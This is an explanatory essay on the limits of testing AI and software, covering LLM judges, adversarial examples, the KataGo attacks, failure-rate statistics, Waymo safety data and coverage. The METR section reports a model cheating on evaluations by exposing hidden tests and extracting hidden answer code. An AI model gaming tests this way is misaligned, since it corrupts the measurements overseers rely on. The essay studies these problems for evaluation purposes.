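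AI judges have done worse on legal work. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) found at best fair agreement between several models and a legal expert, with kappas between 0.2 and 0.4, though its sample of 30 documents was too small for a reliable estimate. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) had GPT-4o mark AI-written answers to a Polish legal exam, given the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis. GPT-4o gave higher marks than the human committee throughout, largely overlooked the legal weaknesses the committee had found, and barely distinguished much better answers from much worse ones. GPT-4o was an old model by then, and newer judges may do better.

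These results are so uneven that good agreement on one task is little reason to trust a judge on another. Developers need to check the judge against experts on the task at hand. Even a judge that always agreed with those experts would repeat their mistakes.

### When the model cheats

People can disagree about whether an output is wrong even when it passes every check, because the model may have cheated to produce it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had this problem in June when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them.

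METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions included code that exposed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

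The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts. Its standard method counts them as failures, which gave about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

Each way of scoring a cheating attempt has a drawback. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most to the estimate. Any cheating that METR failed to detect counts as success under all three methods.

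METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, to conclude that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so some of the disputed attempts may have resulted as much from the test as from the model.

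## How little of the input space tests can reach

Even a tester with a perfect oracle learns only about the inputs they run. These are usually a tiny share of the input space, the set of all inputs the system could receive.

### Dijkstra's multiplier

In *Structured programming*, a working paper from August 1969, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued that programs have far too many possible inputs for sampling to show that they are correct. He wrote that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

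In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra described a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Each integer can take $2^{27}$ values, so there are $2^{54}$ possible pairs, or about $1.8 \times 10^{16}$. One multiplication took some tens of microseconds. At 20 microseconds each, trying every pair would take about 11,400 years, which fits Dijkstra's figure of more than 10,000.

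The circuit would therefore carry out almost none of its possible multiplications before it wore out. Dijkstra argued that engineers still need all of them to be right, because nobody knows in advance which few the circuit will have to do. If engineers treat the circuit as a black box, they can only test a sample of input pairs and may miss whole classes of critical ones. His solution was to reason from the circuit's internal structure.

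The argument doesn't apply when the set of inputs is small. According to the newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, Dijkstra allowed that a tester can prove a function correct by trying every input if there are finitely many. The multiplier's inputs were also finite, but there were too many to try. An 8-bit multiplier has only 65,536 input pairs, and at the same speed a tester could try them all in just over a second. Another example from the newsletter is a date function that only has to work within 10,000 years of today, a range of about 7.3 million dates that a modern computer can test quickly.

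Testers can also run some neural networks on every possible input. A network whose only input is ten yes-or-no answers from a form has 1,024 possible inputs, and a tester can check them all if someone knows the right output for each.

### Counting the digit reader's inputs

The post office's digit reader is not one of these networks. Its input has 784 pixels, and each pixel can take 256 levels of brightness, so the number of possible images is

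$$256^{784} = 2^{6272} \approx 10^{1888}$$

A test set of 10,000 images covers about one in $10^{1884}$ of the possible images. A computer that had tested a billion images a second since the Big Bang would have finished about $4 \times 10^{26}$, still a negligible fraction. Even if every pixel were either black or white, there would be about $10^{236}$ possible images.

### Why one test can stand for many in ordinary code

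Ordinary programs also have too many inputs to try. Lecture slides from the University of Washington (2014) describe a function that takes three whole numbers between 1 and 10,000. The slides call this a trivially small problem, yet testing the function exhaustively would take a trillion runs.

Programmers sort inputs into groups and test a value from each. The same slides describe a square-root function that must report an error for negative numbers and return an approximate root for everything else. The suggested test inputs are −1, 0, 0.5, 1 and 4. The first represents all negative numbers, and the others cover zero, numbers smaller than their root, the point where the two are equal, and numbers larger than their root. If a single branch of the code reports the error for all negative numbers, then −1 and −7,000 follow the same path, so a test of one is good evidence about the other.

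A proof makes this evidence conclusive. The newsletter essay describes dividing the inputs into classes, proving that if the function is right for one member of a class it is right for all of them, and then testing one member of each. Without the proof, a tester can choose the wrong classes. In the essay's example, a function finds a value in a list and returns the element before it. The function fails when the value comes first, because nothing comes before it. A tester who treats "the value is in the list" as one class could easily miss this failure, but a programmer reading the code could spot it.

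The digit reader's calculations fall into groups too, since images that produce the same pattern of active neurons go through the same linear formulas. Each pattern is somewhat like a branch in ordinary code, except that a programmer writes a branch because some inputs need different treatment, whereas nobody chose the network's patterns. Two sevens in the same handwriting may produce different patterns. The network may also classify images that share a pattern as different digits, because the formulas give different scores for different pixels.

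A tester can instead group the images by what they show, for instance by putting all barred sevens together, but the network may not treat all barred sevens alike. Researchers have proposed coverage criteria that specify which parts of a network a test set must exercise, but no known way of grouping inputs lets a tester infer from one correct answer that the network will be correct on the rest of the group.

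### Adversarial examples

Two images that look identical can get different answers. Marijan and Gotlieb (2022), in *Software Testing for Machine Learning*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with finding that small changes to an input can make a classifier get it wrong. That finding dates from 2013, when image classifiers were far weaker than they are now. An input altered slightly, on purpose, to cause an error is called an adversarial example.

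Let $f(x)$ be the digit that the program reports for image $x$, and suppose it is correct. One common definition says that $x'$ is an adversarial example if

$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') \ne f(x)$$

The first condition means that no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$. If no such $x'$ exists, the network is robust at $x$ for that $\varepsilon$. The definition assumes that the right answer stays the same for every permitted change, so $\varepsilon$ has to be small. If $\varepsilon$ is large enough, a permitted change could turn a 7 into an actual 1.

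Even a small $\varepsilon$ allows a vast number of images. If each pixel may change by up to 8 of its 256 levels, it can take at least 9 values, including its original one. (A black pixel can only get brighter, so it has exactly 9.) So at least $9^{784}$, or about $10^{748}$, images lie within that distance of a single tested 7.

Random testing is bad at finding the dangerous ones. Suppose a neuron takes all 784 pixels as input, with weights $w_i$, and a tester changes each pixel by $\delta_i$. The neuron's sum then changes by $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$. If the tester makes every pixel brighter or darker by $\varepsilon$ at random, most of the effects cancel out. If all the weights have the same size $w$, the typical change is $\sqrt{784}\,\varepsilon w = 28\varepsilon w$. An attacker who knows the weights can instead brighten the pixels with positive weights and darken those with negative weights,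 so that every effect adds up:

$$\sum_i |w_i|\,\varepsilon = 784\,\varepsilon w$$

The attacker's change is 28 times as large, although no pixel has changed more than before. For a whole network, the attacker calculates how each pixel affects the final scores, in much the same way as training does for the weights. Marijan and Gotlieb describe an early method, the fast gradient sign method, which showed that linear behaviour with very many inputs is enough to produce adversarial examples. A digit reader could therefore read thousands of randomly speckled images correctly and still fail on an equally faint pattern calculated by an attacker.

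Researchers found similar weaknesses in systems for speech and text. Marijan and Gotlieb report that inserting misleading sentences lowered reading-comprehension systems' score on a standard set of questions from 75% to 36%. The inserted sentences are much easier to notice than faint speckle, but a careful human reader would presumably ignore them.

*Position* (2025), a paper on the security of machine-learning models, describes a cycle in which developers defend against particular attacks and researchers then find others. An attacker needs to find only one weakness that the developers have not covered. Developers used adversarial training, in which the network also learns from adversarial examples, to counter attacks that altered an image in one step. Attackers then switched to altering the image in several steps. They also defeated defensive distillation, which trained networks on the probabilities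 that a network had assigned to each answer.

The problem remains in 2026, at least for language models. OpenAI's new rounds of automated red-teaming on GPT-6 Astra are needed because a model that resisted old jailbreaks can't be relied on to resist new ones. Marijan and Gotlieb likewise argue that, for defences in general, failing to find an adversarial example does not show that none exists, just as a clean test run does not show that a program has no bugs.

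### How a superhuman Go program lost

An opponent in a board game can only make legal moves, whereas an altered image may seem like an unfair test because the attacker changes pixels that no ordinary user would touch. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for weaknesses in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely.

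KataGo's neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, and its search uses both to look ahead. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program considers before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. It had learned by playing against itself, which might be expected to expose any easy way to beat it.

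The researchers trained a second program for the sole purpose of beating KataGo:

1. They started its network with random weights, partly so that it would explore unusual strategies instead of becoming another good Go player.
2. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves.
3. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attackers could run this network on any position but did not use its weights directly.
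4. They began with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the attacker improved, then gave KataGo more search.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the repaired version.

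The researchers repeated the training against the repaired version, and the new attacker found a quite different weakness. It let KataGo build a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounded and captured the group. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often fell sharply only one move before the capture. Training this attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits.

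More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 72% of games at 10 million visits per move, which can take over an hour on a powerful home computer. The 72% figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be below 60% or above 80%.

Human amateurs could beat the attacker at Go, and its strategy was simple enough for people to learn. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied its games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without help from a computer. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a very large advantage. Other players used the same strategy against several other strong Go programs.

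Enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. Ordinary games probably didn't reveal them because good players have little reason to steer a game towards a huge ring of enemy stones, so years of strong play rarely tested such positions.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. In one test against a network from May 2023, it lost all 50 games, even though KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further against the repaired networks, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

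Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair on later networks and tried two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, because they suspected that a network that builds up its view of the board from small patches might have trouble recognising a ring. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board more directly.

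The table gives the results for attackers trained to beat each network by capturing rings. The lower December 2023 figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, an accompanying summary of the research.

| Network | Defence | KataGo's or the new network's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Training on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
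| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same training | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Positions from newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| Modified KataGo | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The repair did not stop a determined attacker, but the rise from 47% to 65% does not mean that KataGo became easier to beat, because the attackers had different amounts of training. Tseng and colleagues also found a new weakness in the December 2023 network, unrelated to rings. Another attacker got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly and won 91% of games at 512 visits, though it won less often when KataGo searched more.

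The nine rounds of training gave some protection. The final network lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. When Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker that had never played the earlier versions, it won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The stronger result in the table came from further training the attacker that had taken part in the nine rounds.

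These results also show how hard it is to group a network's inputs for testing. The networks learned to handle the rings they had seen in training but still failed on slightly different ones. To a human player, the ring attacks are much the same and equally easy to defend against, whatever the size of the ring or the arrangement of stones inside it, so a tester would naturally treat them as one class and try a few examples.

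Tseng and colleagues think that a Go program might become fully robust if it trained against a large enough variety of attacks, because defending against any one fixed attack takes fairly little computation. Finding the attacks takes more, and in their nine rounds it took 18 times as much computation as the defence. The latest KataGo network they measured dates from May 2024, so their win rates may not apply to newer versions.

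### Do the untested inputs matter?

Nearly all of the $10^{1888}$ possible images look like television static and will never appear as the postcode on a letter. One could therefore object that the count is irrelevant, and that a tester needs to cover only the inputs people actually send.

The objection is right about average accuracy. If the post office draws 10,000 scans at random from its mail, the precision of its estimated error rate doesn't depend on how many other images are possible. An opinion pollster likewise doesn't need a larger random sample for a country with more people. The input space is too large for tests to guarantee a correct result on every image, but the contract requires only 98% accuracy.

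But there are too many inputs to test even if we consider only realistic ones. If only one image in $10^{1800}$ were a legible digit, there would still be about $10^{88}$ legible digits, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Some kinds of digit are rare enough for a random sample to miss. Suppose that one digit in 5,000 is a barred 7 and the network misreads all of them. A test set of 10,000 digits would contain two on average, and there is about a 14% chance that it would contain none. Two such errors would lower the measured accuracy by only 0.02 percentage points. But if the post office reads ten million digits a day, the network would misread about 2,000 unaltered images of barred sevens daily.

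A rare failure that is only a nuisance in a digit reader can kill on the road. Marijan and Gotlieb's example of a catastrophic failure is a 2016 crash that killed a Tesla driver who was using Autopilot. The car failed to brake for a lorry crossing its path in daylight. The crash shows that an ordinary scene can be dangerous even when nobody has tampered with it. It doesn't by itself show how much of the problem was a learned fault, because a car also contains sensors and ordinary code.

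The objection is weakest when someone benefits from finding failures. Go players choose moves to beat their opponent, and people who write jailbreaks choose prompts to get past a model's safeguards, so a sample of past inputs is weak evidence of what they will try next. The newsletter essay makes a similar point about ordinary software, where an input that makes a program write outside its allotted memory is a bug even if no normal user would enter it.

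## What failure-free tests show about the failure rate

If a system passes every test, the tester can put a limit on how often it is likely to fail, but cannot conclude that it will never fail. The limit depends on how many tests the tester ran and how they chose the inputs, not on how many inputs are possible.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails each test with probability $p$, independently of the other tests. It passes one test with probability $1-p$, so it passes $n$ tests in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$.

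A tester who has seen no failures can ask how large $p$ could be before such a clean run became implausible. Statisticians often draw that line at 5%. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and taking logarithms gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Turned round, this is the rule of three: after $n$ tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below $3/n$.

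| Failure rate to rule out | Number of clean tests | Time at one test per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 8 hours |
| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion | 95 years |

The 95% confidence means that if the true failure rate were $3/n$ or higher, $n$ tests would all pass at most about 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that this particular system's failure rate is below $3/n$, because that probability also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand.

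Rare failures matter most for systems with many users. A failure that happens once in a million uses has a 99% chance of not appearing in 10,000 tests (0.999999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99), but at a billion uses a day it happens about 1,000 times a day. Passing all 10,000 tests shows only that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, which would allow up to 300,000 failures a day at that volume. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that test sets for language models typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day.

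Requiring a test with no errors makes little sense when the contract allows some. The post office's contract permits errors on 2% of digits, and 149 correct digits in a row would show with 95% confidence that a reader meets it. But a reader with an error rate of 1.5%, which meets the contract, has only about an 11% chance of reading 149 digits without a mistake. The post office does better with a larger sample and a test that allows some errors. If the reader makes 150 errors on 10,000 random digits, the post office can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1.7%.

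Each failure during the tests increases the number of tests needed to support the same claim, from about $3/p$ with no failures to about $4.7/p$ with one and $6.3/p$ with two.

### What the rule assumes

The rule of three applies only when the tests are independent. If 10,000 scans come from only 100 people, they provide much less information about handwriting than 10,000 scans from different people would. If none of the 100 people puts a bar through a 7, the tester can be confident only that fewer than about 3% of writers do, however many digits each person wrote.

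The inputs also have to come from the conditions of use, in the proportions that users will supply them. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, write a network's failure probability as a sum over all inputs. In slightly different notation, it is

$$\sum_x O(x)\,\mathbf{1}[f(x) \ne y(x)]$$

Here $O(x)$ is the probability that a user supplies input $x$, $f(x)$ is the network's answer and $y(x)$ is the correct answer. The bracket is 1 if the network's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. A tester who draws inputs from a distribution other than $O$ estimates a different sum, so distribution shift can make a failure-free test run misleading.

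The same program can therefore have several failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that an operating system's reliability differs greatly between sites. They knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

Finally, the system must stay the same. Suppose a new digit reader has passed 30,000 random tests, enough to support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, and its developers then retrain it on extra barred sevens. Retraining changes the weights, so the new network must pass 30,000 tests without a failure before anyone can make the same claim about it. The tester can reuse the old images if they were not used in the retraining.

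Repairs to ordinary software raise the same difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini observe that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, and that the only way to regain confidence seems to be to run the repaired program for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the repair. A one-line repair is easier to reason about than a retrained network, though.

### Software that must almost never fail

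Using the rule of three to show a low enough failure rate is feasible for a digit reader but not for an airliner. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the most often quoted requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. The requirement formally excluded software faults, but they considered it unreasonable to exempt software where engineers quantify the other risks. The limit is also less strict than it looks, because it corresponds to about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

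Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long engineers would have to test life-critical software. For a system allowed a $10^{-9}$ probability of failure during a ten-hour mission, the average time between failures is $10^{10}$ hours. Engineers would wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure if they tested one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once. A single failure is weak evidence about the rate, so a test with reasonable chances of accepting good software and rejecting bad software would have to run until the third failure, which would take about 342 years with 10,000 copies.

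Debugging doesn't shorten the wait enough. As testers repair faults, the failure rate falls, and a reliability growth model fits a curve to this decline to predict the rate after the latest repair. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to data from an earlier experiment, in which the first bug in a program caused failures on 98% of inputs and the sixth on 0.08%. On their curve, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

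Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found early, so the ones that remain are hard to find and each repair improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

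Engineers could also run several independently written versions and take a vote of their outputs, but programs can share errors just as networks can. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Engineers also can't measure the rate of shared failures directly when it is low enough to be acceptable. If two of three versions failed together once in ten million hours, engineers would have to test them for more than 1,000 years to have a reasonable chance of seeing it.

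These results apply only to some failure rates. Butler and Finelli call rates between $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-7}$ failures per hour moderate reliability, and tests can support claims across at least part of that range. Standards still recommend testing for rates below that range. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, although another part of the standard states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

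### How many miles a driverless car would need

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same formula to driverless cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles ($3/(1.09 \times 10^{-8})$) without a death. This would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

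That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. If deaths do occur, a developer has to estimate their rate, and the precision of the estimate depends on how many there are. The margin of error on a count of $x$ deaths is about $1.96/\sqrt{x}$ of the count. A margin of 20% therefore requires 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles. Showing that the cars are better than people takes longer still:

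| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

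The distance in the last row depends heavily on how much better the cars are. If they reduce deaths by 5%, it rises to 215 billion miles. The human death rate also changes during the test. In 1994, it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show that the cars were safe, and called for other methods, including simulation, accelerated testing and pilot studies.

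### Adding earlier evidence

The rule of three treats every system as if nobody knew anything about it before the tests. Engineers usually do know something, and Bayesian statistics lets them include it. Littlewood and Strigini describe an engineer's earlier beliefs about a failure rate with two numbers, $a$ and $b$. If the system then runs for $t_0$ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for at least another $t$ hours is

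$$\left(\frac{b+t_0}{b+t_0+t}\right)^a$$

If an engineer starts from a kind of complete ignorance, $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, and the formula becomes $t_0/(t_0+t)$. A system that has run for $t_0$ hours without failure then has an even chance of running for another $t_0$ hours without failure, so the engineer would have to observe a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of a billion more. These values also give a 95% probability that the failure rate is below $3/t_0$, which agrees with the rule of three.

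The parameter $b$ represents earlier evidence. With $a = 1$, that evidence counts as $b$ hours of failure-free testing already done, and the system has even odds of surviving another $b + t_0$ hours. If a system should have even odds of surviving a million hours and the budget covers 1,000 hours of testing, $b$ has to be 999,000, so nearly all the confidence must exist before testing starts. Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion from these requirements.

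It is hard to justify a belief that strong. A company might cite its record with the same development method. If the method has succeeded in all $n$ earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the probability of success next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes, the chance of failure is still 1 in 12, far too high to support a claim about one in a billion. The calculation also assumes that the projects were alike, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. The same problem arises when a network is retrained. The old version's record is surely some evidence about the new one, but it is hard to say how much.

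For some conventional software, engineers can argue that the program may have no faults. This helps a great deal in a Bayesian calculation, because a perfect program would pass any number of tests, and each passed test makes it more likely that the program is perfect. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that developers of neural networks can make this argument. Failures of learned models are so easy to find that a perfect model for a real task seems unlikely.

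### Simulating the dangerous moments

Most miles on the road are uneventful and show little about how a car handles danger. A simulator lets developers skip them. Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously once every 10,000 miles, and a driverless car crashes in one such case out of 1,000. The car would then crash this way once every 10 million miles. Developers would need to drive 30 million miles without such a crash to rule out a rate that high. If they simulate only the dangerous cut-ins, they need about 3,000 runs without a crash.

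The saving comes from splitting the crash rate into two parts, how often the situation arises and how often the car fails in it. Developers measure the first part on real roads and the second in the simulator. More generally, they can draw simulated situations from any distribution $Q$ that favours danger and correct for the bias with weights, a technique known as importance sampling:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\text{failure in } x_i]\,\frac{O(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}$$

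If the simulator produces a situation 10,000 times as often as real traffic does, a crash in that situation counts one ten-thousandth as much.

The weights are only as accurate as the developers' knowledge of real traffic. If dangerous cut-ins are twice as common as they think, the true crash rate from them is twice the estimate. A situation the simulator never produces contributes nothing to the estimate, even if real cars crash in it every week. The simulated cars, pedestrians and camera images also have to resemble real ones closely enough for the network to fail in the same situations. A simulator can greatly reduce the number of runs, but developers then have to justify their model of real driving.

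Searching for failures without weighting them by how likely they are to occur does not estimate a failure rate. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can find behaviour too rare ever to occur in practice, and can miss other behaviour by looking in the wrong place.

Butler and Finelli considered another way to speed up testing: feeding a program its inputs faster than it would receive them in use. This works well for slow systems. If a system receives one input a month and a computer can test an input in a tenth of a second, testing takes 16 days instead of a million years. The method does little for flight control, where the software already handles ten or more inputs a second.

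### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

A test that records only pass or fail doesn't show how close the system came to failing. A language model often gives different answers to the same query, so a tester can repeat the query many times and measure what share of the answers are bad. Jones and colleagues call this share the query's elicitation probability. Two queries can both get a safe answer on the first attempt even if one would produce a dangerous answer once in 100 attempts and the other once in a billion.

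Their method forecasts the worst query in a large set from the worst queries in a small one:

1. Take a sample of, say, 1,000 queries and measure the elicitation probability of each.
2. Convert each probability $p$ to a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$, which spreads out the very small values.
3. Keep the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of how rare such a query is.
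4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use.

On this line, $-\ln p$ for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. Then $-\ln p$ falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Another fall of a third gives a probability of about 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000, and the next gives about 1.7% for the worst in 100,000. A developer could therefore get early warning of dangerous answers from a small test that produced none.

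Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each substance and measured how likely several Claude models were to give a particular harmful answer. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. In a wider set of trials on forecasting the worst query, 72% of the forecasts were that close.

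The average error in the wider trials was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% describes the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of the probabilities were so small that even an error of this size made little practical difference. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind, and they occurred 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

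The results were better in a smaller trial closer to real use. The researchers sampled at least 100 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telltale keyword anywhere in each answer. The average error was a factor of about 1.5, and 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

The forecasts in these trials all reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would require running that many. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue further. But Butler and Finelli had earlier warned that there is little reason to believe a reliability model that is accurate at moderate failure rates remains accurate at extremely low ones. The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries in use. People trying to extract dangerous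 information adapt to the model, and the trials did not include them.

### What driverless cars have shown since

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their paper, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. Its successor, Waymo, has since driven many more while carrying passengers. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

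Chance cannot explain differences of this size. Waymo estimates that it avoided 55 serious crashes, which implies that it had about three where it expected human drivers to have about 58. With a count of three, the usual 95% interval for the underlying number is 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction would be between 85% and 99% if the figure of 58 is right. Kalra and Paddock's largest distances apply to cars that are slightly better than people, and a difference this large can be detected in far fewer miles.

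The weak point is the figure for human drivers, which Waymo estimates itself. It uses police reports and mileage from the areas where it operates, and applies a 32% correction to injury crashes because people don't report all of them. In an outside check, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research body of the American car insurers, compared about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles in the same places. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent for Waymo, very close to the company's own figure.

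Companies must report minor contacts that ordinary drivers would never mention to the police, so the IIHS also had to decide which crashes to count. Its researchers judged that a person would normally report only 22% of the 736 reported crashes of automated vehicles. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* adds that they could calculate a rate for Waymo only because it volunteers its driverless mileage, which other companies need not disclose. Compared with human drivers, Waymo had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

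Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports critics' argument that the average human fleet includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison with Waymo may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. This objection matters to anyone asking whether Waymo's software drives better than an attentive person in a new car, but less to a city deciding whether to replace some of its present traffic with robotaxis.

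Whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers remains an open question. Waymo's total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but at the 2013 national rate human drivers would cause only about three deaths over that distance. Even if Waymo's cars had caused no deaths, the total would fall just short of showing, at 95% confidence, that their rate is lower. Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

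The miles also span several years and presumably many versions of the software, so the average may not describe the version now on the road. And a low average does not rule out failures in one particular situation, such as those of Waymo's cars around stopped school buses.

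## Measuring how thorough a test set is

Even a large number of tests can mostly repeat one another, as when a car drives a million miles on the same dry motorway. Engineers measure how thorough their tests are with a coverage criterion, a rule that specifies which parts of a program, a network or an input space a test set must exercise. Coverage is the share of those parts that the tests have exercised.

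### Coverage of code

For ordinary programs, the simplest criterion is line coverage, the share of lines that run in at least one test. Branch coverage is stricter and requires tests that take both paths at every "if".

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the value of coverage with a program that goes wrong only when its input is the hexadecimal number 0xdeadbeef. If the input can be any 32-bit number, a random test has about one chance in 4.3 billion of finding the bug. But a coverage tool will show that no test has run the faulty line. A tester can then read the condition above that line and write a test that meets it.

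Covering a line doesn't show that it is correct. A line that divides 100 by the input works for 5 and crashes for 0, but a single test with 5 covers it. Coverage is more useful for finding gaps, because tests can't reveal a fault in a line they never run.

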